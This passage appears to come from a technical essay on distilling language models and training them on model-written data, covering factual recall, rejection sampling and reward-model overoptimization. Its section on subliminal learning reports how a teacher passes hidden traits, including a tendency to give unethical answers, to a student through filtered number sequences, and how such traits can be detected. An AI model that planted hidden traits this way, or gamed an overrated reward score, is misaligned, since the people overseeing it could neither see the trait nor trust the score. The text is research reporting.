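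Factual knowledge doesn't improve along with reasoning and can get worse. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared R1's students with the models they started from. On TriviaQA, the 8B Llama student's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2%, and the 14B Qwen student's fell from 64.3% to 58.6%. The 70B Llama student gained a point on TriviaQA but fell from 21.9% to 16.9% on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. These comparisons don't separate forgetting from other effects of the training, such as the change in how the models answer.

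The teacher may also be a poor source of facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that R1's long answers contained a smaller share of true claims than DeepSeek-V3's, even though R1 gave fewer details. But DeepSeek reports that R1 scored higher on SimpleQA, with 30.1% to V3's 24.9%. So R1 seems to be better than V3 at recalling a single fact and worse at keeping a long answer accurate.

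### Facts and the teacher's uncertainty

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation can slow the learning of facts even when the student is training on the correct text. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model continues to predict raw text, but from a smaller and better selection. Unlike in Alpaca and R1, the teacher in this experiment doesn't write any text. Both models read the same existing documents, and at each position the student learns partly from the actual next token and partly from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens.

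The student was the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model family, and had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. He and colleagues trained it on another 60 billion, with the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models as teachers. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, distillation improved reasoning but lowered scores on factual questions. This held for all three teacher sizes, both directions of the KL divergence and every weight they gave the teacher. When they trained a student from scratch on the same mix of documents, moderate distillation with the forward KL improved both reasoning and factual scores.

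A little algebra shows how the teacher can get in the way. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the token that actually comes next, $t$ the teacher's probability for it, and $\alpha$ the weight on the teacher. At each training step, the upward push on the score of the actual next token is proportional to

$$\text{ordinary training: } 1 - p \qquad\qquad \text{forward-KL distillation: } (1-\alpha) + \alpha t - p$$

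Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher's prediction has half the weight in the training target. If the teacher gives the token 0.95, the push toward it is 0.965, close to the 0.99 of ordinary training. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the push drops to 0.515. A low teacher probability therefore nearly halves what the student learns from the correct token. He et al. measured a similar reduction for the facts on which the teacher was least certain.

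This matters in mid-training because those are mostly the facts the student still has to learn. He and colleagues sorted factual questions into five groups by entropy, meaning how widely the teacher spread its probability for the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student got that token right for 67% of the questions in the lowest-entropy group and 5% in the highest. The same facts are presumably hard for both models because they are rare in text. A student starting from scratch still has to learn the easy facts too, and a confident teacher helps it learn those faster.

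Maths and instruction-following text is more predictable, so the teacher is usually confident and correct on it, which is why the same loss helps reasoning.

Switch Distillation, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, uses the teacher only where it is confident. In each batch, the student learns the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest through distillation with the reverse KL, and it learns the rest through ordinary next-token prediction. The table gives average scores with the 7B teacher; in the middle row, the teacher has half the weight.

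| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after post-training | Factual recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward-KL distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The loss of factual recall is small, about one point in 30, and the same post-training removes it even for ordinary distillation. Switching recovers only 0.3 points of recall during mid-training, and its main benefit is that it nearly doubles the gain in reasoning. Much of this benefit comes from choosing the tokens by entropy, since the reasoning score was 6.5 points lower when He and colleagues picked the same number of tokens at random.

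These numbers don't carry over directly to training on generated text. When the teacher writes the text, there is no known correct token to use instead, and the teacher will often get facts wrong when it is unsure of them. Uncertain facts should therefore be a bigger problem for Alpaca-style distillation than for the student models of He and colleagues.

A developer also cannot assume that the teacher's probabilities will favour a correct answer over a wrong one. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7B Qwen model write several responses to each prompt, then used larger Qwen teachers to compute a distillation loss for each response. A wrong response had a lower loss than a correct one for 35 to 39% of maths prompts, depending on the teacher and the test, and for 60 to 66% of prompts on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. The loss adds up over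 tokens, so response length may explain part of this, but the teacher's probabilities were again a more reliable sign of correctness in maths than on factual questions.

### Traits with no visible trace in the data

Teacher models can pass some traits to students through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and their paper later appeared in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, they gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal.

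Later replications follow the same steps. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tell the teacher to love cats in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The teacher then continues lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards any response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, which leaves 10,000 examples. The student trains on these without seeing the instruction about cats. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

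Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data, yet the students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous responses. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits have also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

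Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed something, Scientific American reported. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait. The effect also depended on the two models being closely related, for example separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint about owls, an unrelated student should have picked it up too.

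Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why the shared starting point matters, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that teacher and student both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and that fine-tuning has moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts change when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

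$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the prompts are about, the student never moves away from the teacher overall, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's outputs on these prompts have changed at all. This doesn't guarantee that the liking for owls will transfer, because the movement may affect other things that changed in the teacher. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different starting point, because the same parameters have different functions in that student.

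A teacher that only has a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so the explanation for that case must be somewhat different. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations, the values a network computes internally as it reads text, in a roughly constant direction. Training on the numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it was writing the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Adding the direction to a model that hadn't been trained on the numbers was enough to produce the preference.

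This also explains why the relationship between the models matters. Each model has its own direction for "cats", and adding it affects the numbers the model writes in a way specific to that model. When Blank and colleagues applied OLMo's trait directions, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change the model's stated preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

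The effect is fragile, so its practical importance is less clear. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, the setting that determines the size of this addition, using a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student, Qwen, named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters.

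The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. It's unclear whether that explains the effect in commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses.

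Subliminal learning is probably not just an artefact of LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it by fine-tuning only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They also cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Using a different base model for the student therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Self-training lacks even this protection because the teacher and student are always related.

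Hu and colleagues offer a way to detect traits that have no visible content, which content filters can't catch. They keep the model's parameters fixed and look for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. The loss splits into entropy and KL divergence as before, so in theory it is lowest for the teacher's own prompt. Because they can't search every possible prompt, they first find a list of numbers that works well in place of one, then have the model put it into words and keep the sentences that lower the loss. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, while seven standard search methods never did. The method sometimes named the trait even when training on the data had not changed the student, so a dataset can carry a trait that doesn't show up in the first model trained on it.

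### Confidence

LLaMA copied ChatGPT's authoritative tone, which is a matter of style, but distillation also affects the confidence estimates that recent reasoning models give with their answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given something helpful, such as a correct solution. The teacher then supplies probabilities for each token the student writes, including the statement of confidence at the end. A teacher that has the solution has good reason to be nearly certain, but the student learns to express the same certainty without having the solution.

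This is another case of knowledge mismatch, in the model's confidence rather than its answers. A student that solves a type of question 30% of the time should report a confidence of 0.3, however well the teacher does when it has the solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on 8B Qwen and 7B Olmo models, using science questions and tasks that require calling software tools. Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, which shrank the gap between the two that the paper uses to measure overconfidence. On science questions, one method raised Qwen's average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

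The stronger evidence is that a model's confidence can stop being informative after distillation. On the tool tasks, Qwen gave a correct response strictly higher confidence than a wrong one 39.6% of the time before distillation and 8.5% afterward. It had begun to report near-certainty for almost everything, so its confidence was no use for deciding which answers to check. Olmo, however, improved on the same tasks, from 35.1% to 50.3%.

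Something similar can happen within a chain of reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the individual reasoning steps of a model distilled to answer medical questions. The student chose more correct answers, and its confidence in them became better calibrated, but more of the factual claims in its reasoning were false. Its use of hedging words barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the study's measure. Hedged steps were still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the others, so hedging remained a sign of likely error, but it did not increase enough to match the higher error rate.

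Students don't have to inherit the teacher's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a student's pattern of confidence depends on the labels it trains on, even for questions outside the training domain. Zhang and colleagues use this by changing the confidence labels. They sample several responses from the student for each training question, then replace the stated confidence, both in the student's response and in the material the teacher sees, with the fraction of samples that are correct. The teacher still guides the reasoning, and eight samples per question are enough. On the tool tasks, Qwen went from 32.0 points overconfident to 0.7 points underconfident, while its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. Olmo remained 17 points overconfident on the same tasks.

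## Training on the best of several responses

A student that imitates all of a teacher's responses learns the bad ones along with the good. A developer can instead collect several responses to each prompt, score them, and train only on the best. Often the student itself writes them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this procedure, usually called rejection sampling. In outline, the developer does the following:

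1. Choose the prompts, often the same ones as for supervised fine-tuning.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current model, typically 10 to 30.
3. Score each response with a verifier, such as a reward model, a set of software tests or a list of known answers.
4. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or every response that passes.
5. Fine-tune on the kept responses with the ordinary supervised loss.
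6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, if another round seems worthwhile.

Choosing among responses only matters if they differ, so developers sample with some randomness, which is set by the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token and would write the same response $n$ times. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range.

Some chat products run the first four steps while the user waits and return the winner without training on it. Fine-tuning on the winners is meant to make the model write a similar response on the first attempt, so that the developer needs to generate the extra samples only for training.

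### From human raters to answer keys

Human labellers scored the samples used to train some of OpenAI's early instruction-following models. OpenAI's model index lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of earlier models, with few if any from base models. OpenAI published little else about the method, and did not say how many samples the labellers saw or how much training on the rated samples improved the models. For months, outside researchers assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning, and they blamed this for the model giving nearly the same answer every time. They may have been partly right, since some of the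 rated samples could have come from models trained that way. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for the next model, text-davinci-003, whose outputs were later used to train Alpaca.

Meta used a reward model, which predicts human preference, instead of labellers to choose responses. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company drew several responses to each prompt from its latest chat model and fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. With up to 100 samples, the highest score kept rising with the number of samples while the median stayed flat. The gap between the two is the most that selection could gain. Meta generated the samples only with its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and also trained the smaller models on the selected responses, which is distillation.

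After the initial fine-tuning, Meta used only this method up to the fourth version of the chat model. By the third version, Meta's reward models scored the chat model's responses higher than ChatGPT's more than half the time, for both helpfulness and safety. This is weak evidence that the responses were better, because Meta had used the same kind of reward models to pick the training data. People who compared the final 70B model with ChatGPT preferred the 70B model 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, so the two were about even.

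If a task has known answers, the developer can check responses against them without labellers or a reward model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. They took one response per question, at or near the lowest temperature, and kept it if the answer was right. They then fine-tuned the original model on the kept responses and repeated the process, using the fine-tuned model to write the next set of responses.

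Questions that the model keeps getting wrong never enter the training data this way. For these, Zelikman and colleagues used what they called rationalization: they gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% when shown a few worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, while a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, and rationalization contributed little.

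In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human solutions and then drew many more samples, 100 for each training question. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and, from the rest, kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the base model again on these and the human solutions together.

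| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy, selected samples added | Correct samples per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model produced the most correct solutions but gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training questions and mostly repeated the same solutions. For the other models, keeping duplicates made little difference to accuracy, so the gain depended on the number of different solutions. Pooling solutions from several models added more variety and raised the 7B LLaMA's accuracy to 49.3%.

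Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a method called ReST-EM to larger models and harder problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks from the APPS dataset. They checked the solutions against known answers and ran the programs on test cases. In each round they started again from the base version of Google's PaLM 2 and fine-tuned it on the responses that passed. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on both benchmarks, with slightly larger gains for larger models.

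Repeating the process helped in maths. The largest model reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On the coding tasks, a second round made the model worse on new problems while its score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. In both maths and coding, most of the improvement came in the first round.

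### How far selection can move a model

Suppose that each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of getting at least one that passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 16$ this is $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.815$, so a model that solves a type of problem one time in ten can supply at least one correct solution to about four in five of them. If the developer samples 16 responses to each of 1,000 such problems, about 1,600 of the 16,000 responses will be correct, and they will cover about 815 problems. The developer would need 44 samples per problem to cover 99% of them. For harder problems with $p = 0.01$, 16 samples per problem cover only 15%.

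A second formula measures how much the selected responses differ from what the model normally writes. Rank all possible responses by score, and let a response's position $u$ be the share of the model's own responses that score no higher. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ lands below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

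$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so it grows slowly with the number of samples. It is also the forward KL that training the student on the winning responses has to eliminate.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice and no two responses have the same score. If the model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ is. They also proved that the best of $n$ beats a fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n = 16$.

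Pass-or-fail scoring produces many ties, so the worked example falls below the bound too. Choosing the best of 16 raises the probability of a correct response from 0.1 to 0.815, and the divergence is

$$0.815 \log\frac{0.815}{0.1} + 0.185 \log\frac{0.185}{0.9} = 1.42$$

STaR and ReST-EM instead drop a prompt when no response passes. The responses they keep are samples from the model's distribution restricted to passing responses, so each is $1/p$ times as probable as before. The divergence is $\log(1/p)$ for any $n$, or 2.30 when $p = 0.1$. Drawing more samples brings more prompts into the training data but doesn't change what the model should learn from each prompt.

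### Why this differs from plain imitation

If a developer fine-tuned a student on its own samples without selecting among them, the teacher's and student's distributions would be identical, so the divergence would be zero and the training would change nothing on average. Any improvement therefore has to come from the score used to select samples. If the developer keeps every sample that passes, each one carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, where $p$ is the probability that a sample passes. A correct solution to a problem that the student solves one time in ten carries 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for one it solves nine times in ten.

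Selection also limits how far the training data can depart from what the student would already write. Another model may state a fact, such as the film title *Solo*, to which the student gives almost no probability. Choosing the best of 16 of the student's own responses makes any response at most 16 times as probable as before. *ActICL* (2026) gives a similar reason for having each model learn from its own successful runs, which keeps the training within behaviour the model can already reach.

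Singh and colleagues tested whether this closeness helps. They trained a model on human solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems, one per problem, and separately on one correct solution per problem that the model had written itself. It did better with its own solutions, and the researchers suggest this is because they were closer to what it would write anyway. But a smaller PaLM 2 model did better when trained on the largest one's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. So for maths, covering more problems can matter more than training the student on its own solutions.

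Selecting correct responses doesn't remove knowledge mismatch on factual questions, because the verifier can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. If a student answers "Texas" with probability 0.1 whenever it doesn't know which state a town is in, then with 16 samples per question it will name the right state at least once for 81% of the unfamiliar towns in Texas. Training on those answers teaches it to guess, much as training on a teacher's answers would. Something like this may explain why, according to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR's gains in accuracy often come with a large loss of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

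### What goes wrong

Easy prompts can crowd out hard ones. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with $p = 0.9$ yields about 29 correct solutions and one with $p = 0.1$ yields about three. The easy problem has nine times as much weight in training, although each of its solutions teaches the student far less. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem, which cuts that ratio to about three. Selecting with a reward model can cause the same imbalance if the developer keeps the highest-scoring responses overall instead of the best response to each prompt. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four responses each, the top five responses include two for one prompt and none for another.

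Several developers now choose prompts by how often the model succeeds. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains a web-search agent, runs every query four times and keeps only those with both successes and failures. For each of these, it takes the correct run that used the fewest searches and tokens. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) adds a controlled share of easy prompts to those with uncertain outcomes. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) concentrates its sampling on the 32,737 of 45,792 problems that the model solved at most once in four attempts. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. A model that solves a query one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing all four times, so *SlimSearcher* would usually discard that query.

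Another weakness of checking responses against an answer key is that wrong reasoning can still lead to a right answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the model guesses on each of 16 samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 97%. Drawing more samples therefore lets in more bad reasoning along with the good. Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they tried sampling at higher temperatures in place of rationalization. The resulting models were consistently worse, and on addition problems the written working became nonsensical. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization also produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

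It's unclear how much this matters for stronger models. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found that flawed reasoning taught a student model nearly as much as correct solutions did. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers at the start, so it probably depended more on the steps being right. Some developers check more than the answer anyway. Yuan and colleagues recomputed every calculation, and *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) uses a second model to look for shortcuts in a search agent's successful runs.

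A reward model raises a different problem, because the response it scores highest is often one it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then picked the best of $n$ responses with a small model and scored the chosen response with the 6-billion-parameter model.

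As $n$ grew, the true score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the improvement follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the small reward model and its training data. The improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. Simple random error can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting harder would bring smaller true gains than expected but never a loss. The errors must have had more structure than that, for example types of response that the model consistently overrated.

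Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70B reward model as the truth and asked how the best achievable result depends on $M$, the number of labelled comparisons. Their theory predicts a gain proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond a certain point, more selection is useless without more labels. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and tried up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak true score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in some of the tests. Progress by this route is slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

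Drawing 10 to 30 samples is mild selection by these standards, but the effect compounds over rounds. If a student learned perfectly to write its best of 16, picking the best of 16 again would be equivalent to picking the best of 256 original responses. After four rounds it would be the best of 65,536, more than Gao and colleagues tried. Real students learn imperfectly, though, and Meta scored each new round with the best reward model it had by then. Meta also compared its scores with those of a more general reward model and found no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. Test suites and answer keys have flaws too, but how accurate a verifier must be is a separate question.

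Repeated selection can also make a model forget. At first, Meta trained each version of Llama 2's chat model only on samples from the previous version. Most abilities improved, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. A plausible explanation is that few prompts asked for poems, so each new set of samples contained few rhymes.

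Singh and colleagues reduced this kind of drift by restarting from the base model in every round. Continuing from the previous round's model worked about equally well on APPS, but much less well on HumanEval, a set of coding problems they hadn't trained on.

### Selection and reinforcement learning today

Meta was still using the method a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and using a reward model to select the best one.

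The main change since then is that developers often run reinforcement learning first, then use selected responses from the resulting model to train another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training separate expert models for fields such as maths and code, with reinforcement learning as the last step. DeepSeek then sampled responses from these experts and kept the good ones as fine-tuning data for the final model. It aimed to combine the accuracy of R1's long reasoning with shorter, clearer answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar step for R1's own reasoning examples.

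*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical tasks, whose developers select responses between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage teaches the model to reason, which takes a lot of computation on a large scale. The developers then sample four responses to each of a much larger set of queries and filter them, leaving about a million examples. They train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and start the second stage from the resulting model. Other developers combine models without selecting finished responses. DeepSeek still trains specialist models with reinforcement learning, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation has replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage that used to follow.

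The benefit varies a lot. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that two rounds of selection improved an agent by 5 points on tasks where information arrives continuously and by 17 on tasks with separate turns. There were only 200 test cases, so it's hard to tell whether the second round added anything to the first. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) found no gain for a 1.7B recommendation model. Its developers drew eight samples per prompt and kept the first that passed, and the model's score went from 0.225 to 0.223.

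Unlike selection, reinforcement learning also learns from the rejected responses. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates a basic form of it in which failed responses contribute nothing. For responses $y_i$ with scores $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and $\bar{r}$ for the average score on that prompt, the two methods change the parameters in the directions

$$\text{selection: } \sum_i r_i \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) \qquad\quad \text{reinforcement learning: } \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}) \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

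The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in parameters that most quickly increases the expression after it. Suppose 2 of 16 responses are correct, so $\bar{r} = 0.125$. Selection gives each correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Reinforcement learning gives each correct response a weight of 0.875 and each wrong one a weight of −0.125, which makes the wrong one less probable. If all 16 are correct, every weight in reinforcement learning is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whereas selection without a limit would add all 16 to the training data.

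For one small step on fresh samples, selection and reinforcement learning have the same effect on average, because making some responses more probable makes the others less so. Their effects diverge as training continues. Selection takes many steps on samples from the old model, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones and can correct mistakes that the model has just begun to make. *Llama 2* describes this as breadth versus depth and adds that the difference shrinks when the developer repeats the selection over several rounds. Selection is simpler to run, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues it reached a given score with a much smaller KL divergence, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

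Failed responses can be useful in supervised fine-tuning as well. An agent fixing a software bug may take dozens of sensible steps and one bad one, and ordinary selection discards the whole run. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had another model judge each step of the failed runs. They left the bad steps in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the student could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, training only on successful runs raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%, while also training on the good steps of failed runs raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

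Selection can still help when a model also learns from rejected responses. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports on Qwen models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then rejection sampling, then direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The 8B model scored 42.8% on chemistry problems with all three stages and 37.1% without rejection sampling. The 27B model, which already scored 79.0% after supervised fine-tuning, reached 79.6% with rejection sampling and 78.8% without it.

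## Why model-written responses became good training data after 2023

Developers already knew how to select good responses in 2022, when STaR appeared, so selection can't by itself explain why opinion changed after 2023. The models that write training data also came to make fewer errors and became able to judge one another's responses. Student models knew more before fine-tuning, which may have reduced knowledge mismatch. Developers also found a practical way to correct what a student writes, instead of only giving it a teacher's responses to copy.

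### Better generators and the GPT-4 threshold

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, argues that synthetic data worked in post-training only once models in the class of GPT-4 existed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Lambert considers Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the first ChatGPT, too unreliable to write training data or supervise the process. This is a practitioner's judgement and isn't based on an experiment that compared different models as generators.

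Taken literally, the claim that model-written responses became good training data only after 2023 is too strong. GPT-3 learned to follow instructions from its own examples, many of them faulty. Alpaca learned from text-davinci-003, GPT-J improved by training on its own reasoning, and Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2's chat model on that model's best responses. Lambert, too, called Alpaca and Vicuna, a similar model, impressive for their size in his 2023 Interconnects article *Synthetic data*.

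But none of these developers relied on the model alone to give correct answers. GPT-3 and Alpaca mainly had to learn a format, which flawed examples can teach. For GPT-J, the developers had an answer key, and for Llama 2, they had a reward model trained on human preferences. A narrower version of Lambert's claim fits these cases better: with GPT-4-class models, developers could use responses to ordinary prompts without an answer key or a human rater, because the responses were usually right and a second model could catch many of the mistakes.

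Small gains in accuracy matter most for long responses. If each step of a solution is right with probability $a$, independently of the others, all $k$ steps are right with probability $a^k$. For 20 steps, raising $a$ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the share of fully correct solutions from 36% to 82%. Better generators therefore made it possible to train on long worked solutions, which account for most of the recent growth in fine-tuning datasets. The prompt and token counts below come from Lambert, and most are approximate.

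| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has nearly as many prompts as OpenThoughts 3, but the OpenThoughts responses are about 17 times as long because they include written reasoning. People wrote less and less of these training responses. Nvidia reported in 2024 that models had generated more than 98% of the data it used to turn the Nemotron-4 340B base model into an assistant.

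More data of this kind brings diminishing returns. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 OpenThoughts 3 prompts. The lab estimates from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

A more accurate teacher doesn't remove knowledge mismatch, since true answers can cause it too. Better teachers have usually learned more facts, so the mismatch with a given student should grow. Fewer errors in the data therefore can't fully explain why model-written responses became good training data.

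### Models as judges

The case for a threshold is stronger for judging than for writing. In 2023 Lambert recalled that the original ChatGPT model had trouble returning a single whole number from 1 to 10 in brackets, which newer models did easily. A program can't collect scores from a judge that doesn't reliably produce them. (Chen and colleagues did get ChatGPT to grade all of Alpaca's data that year, so it wasn't useless.)

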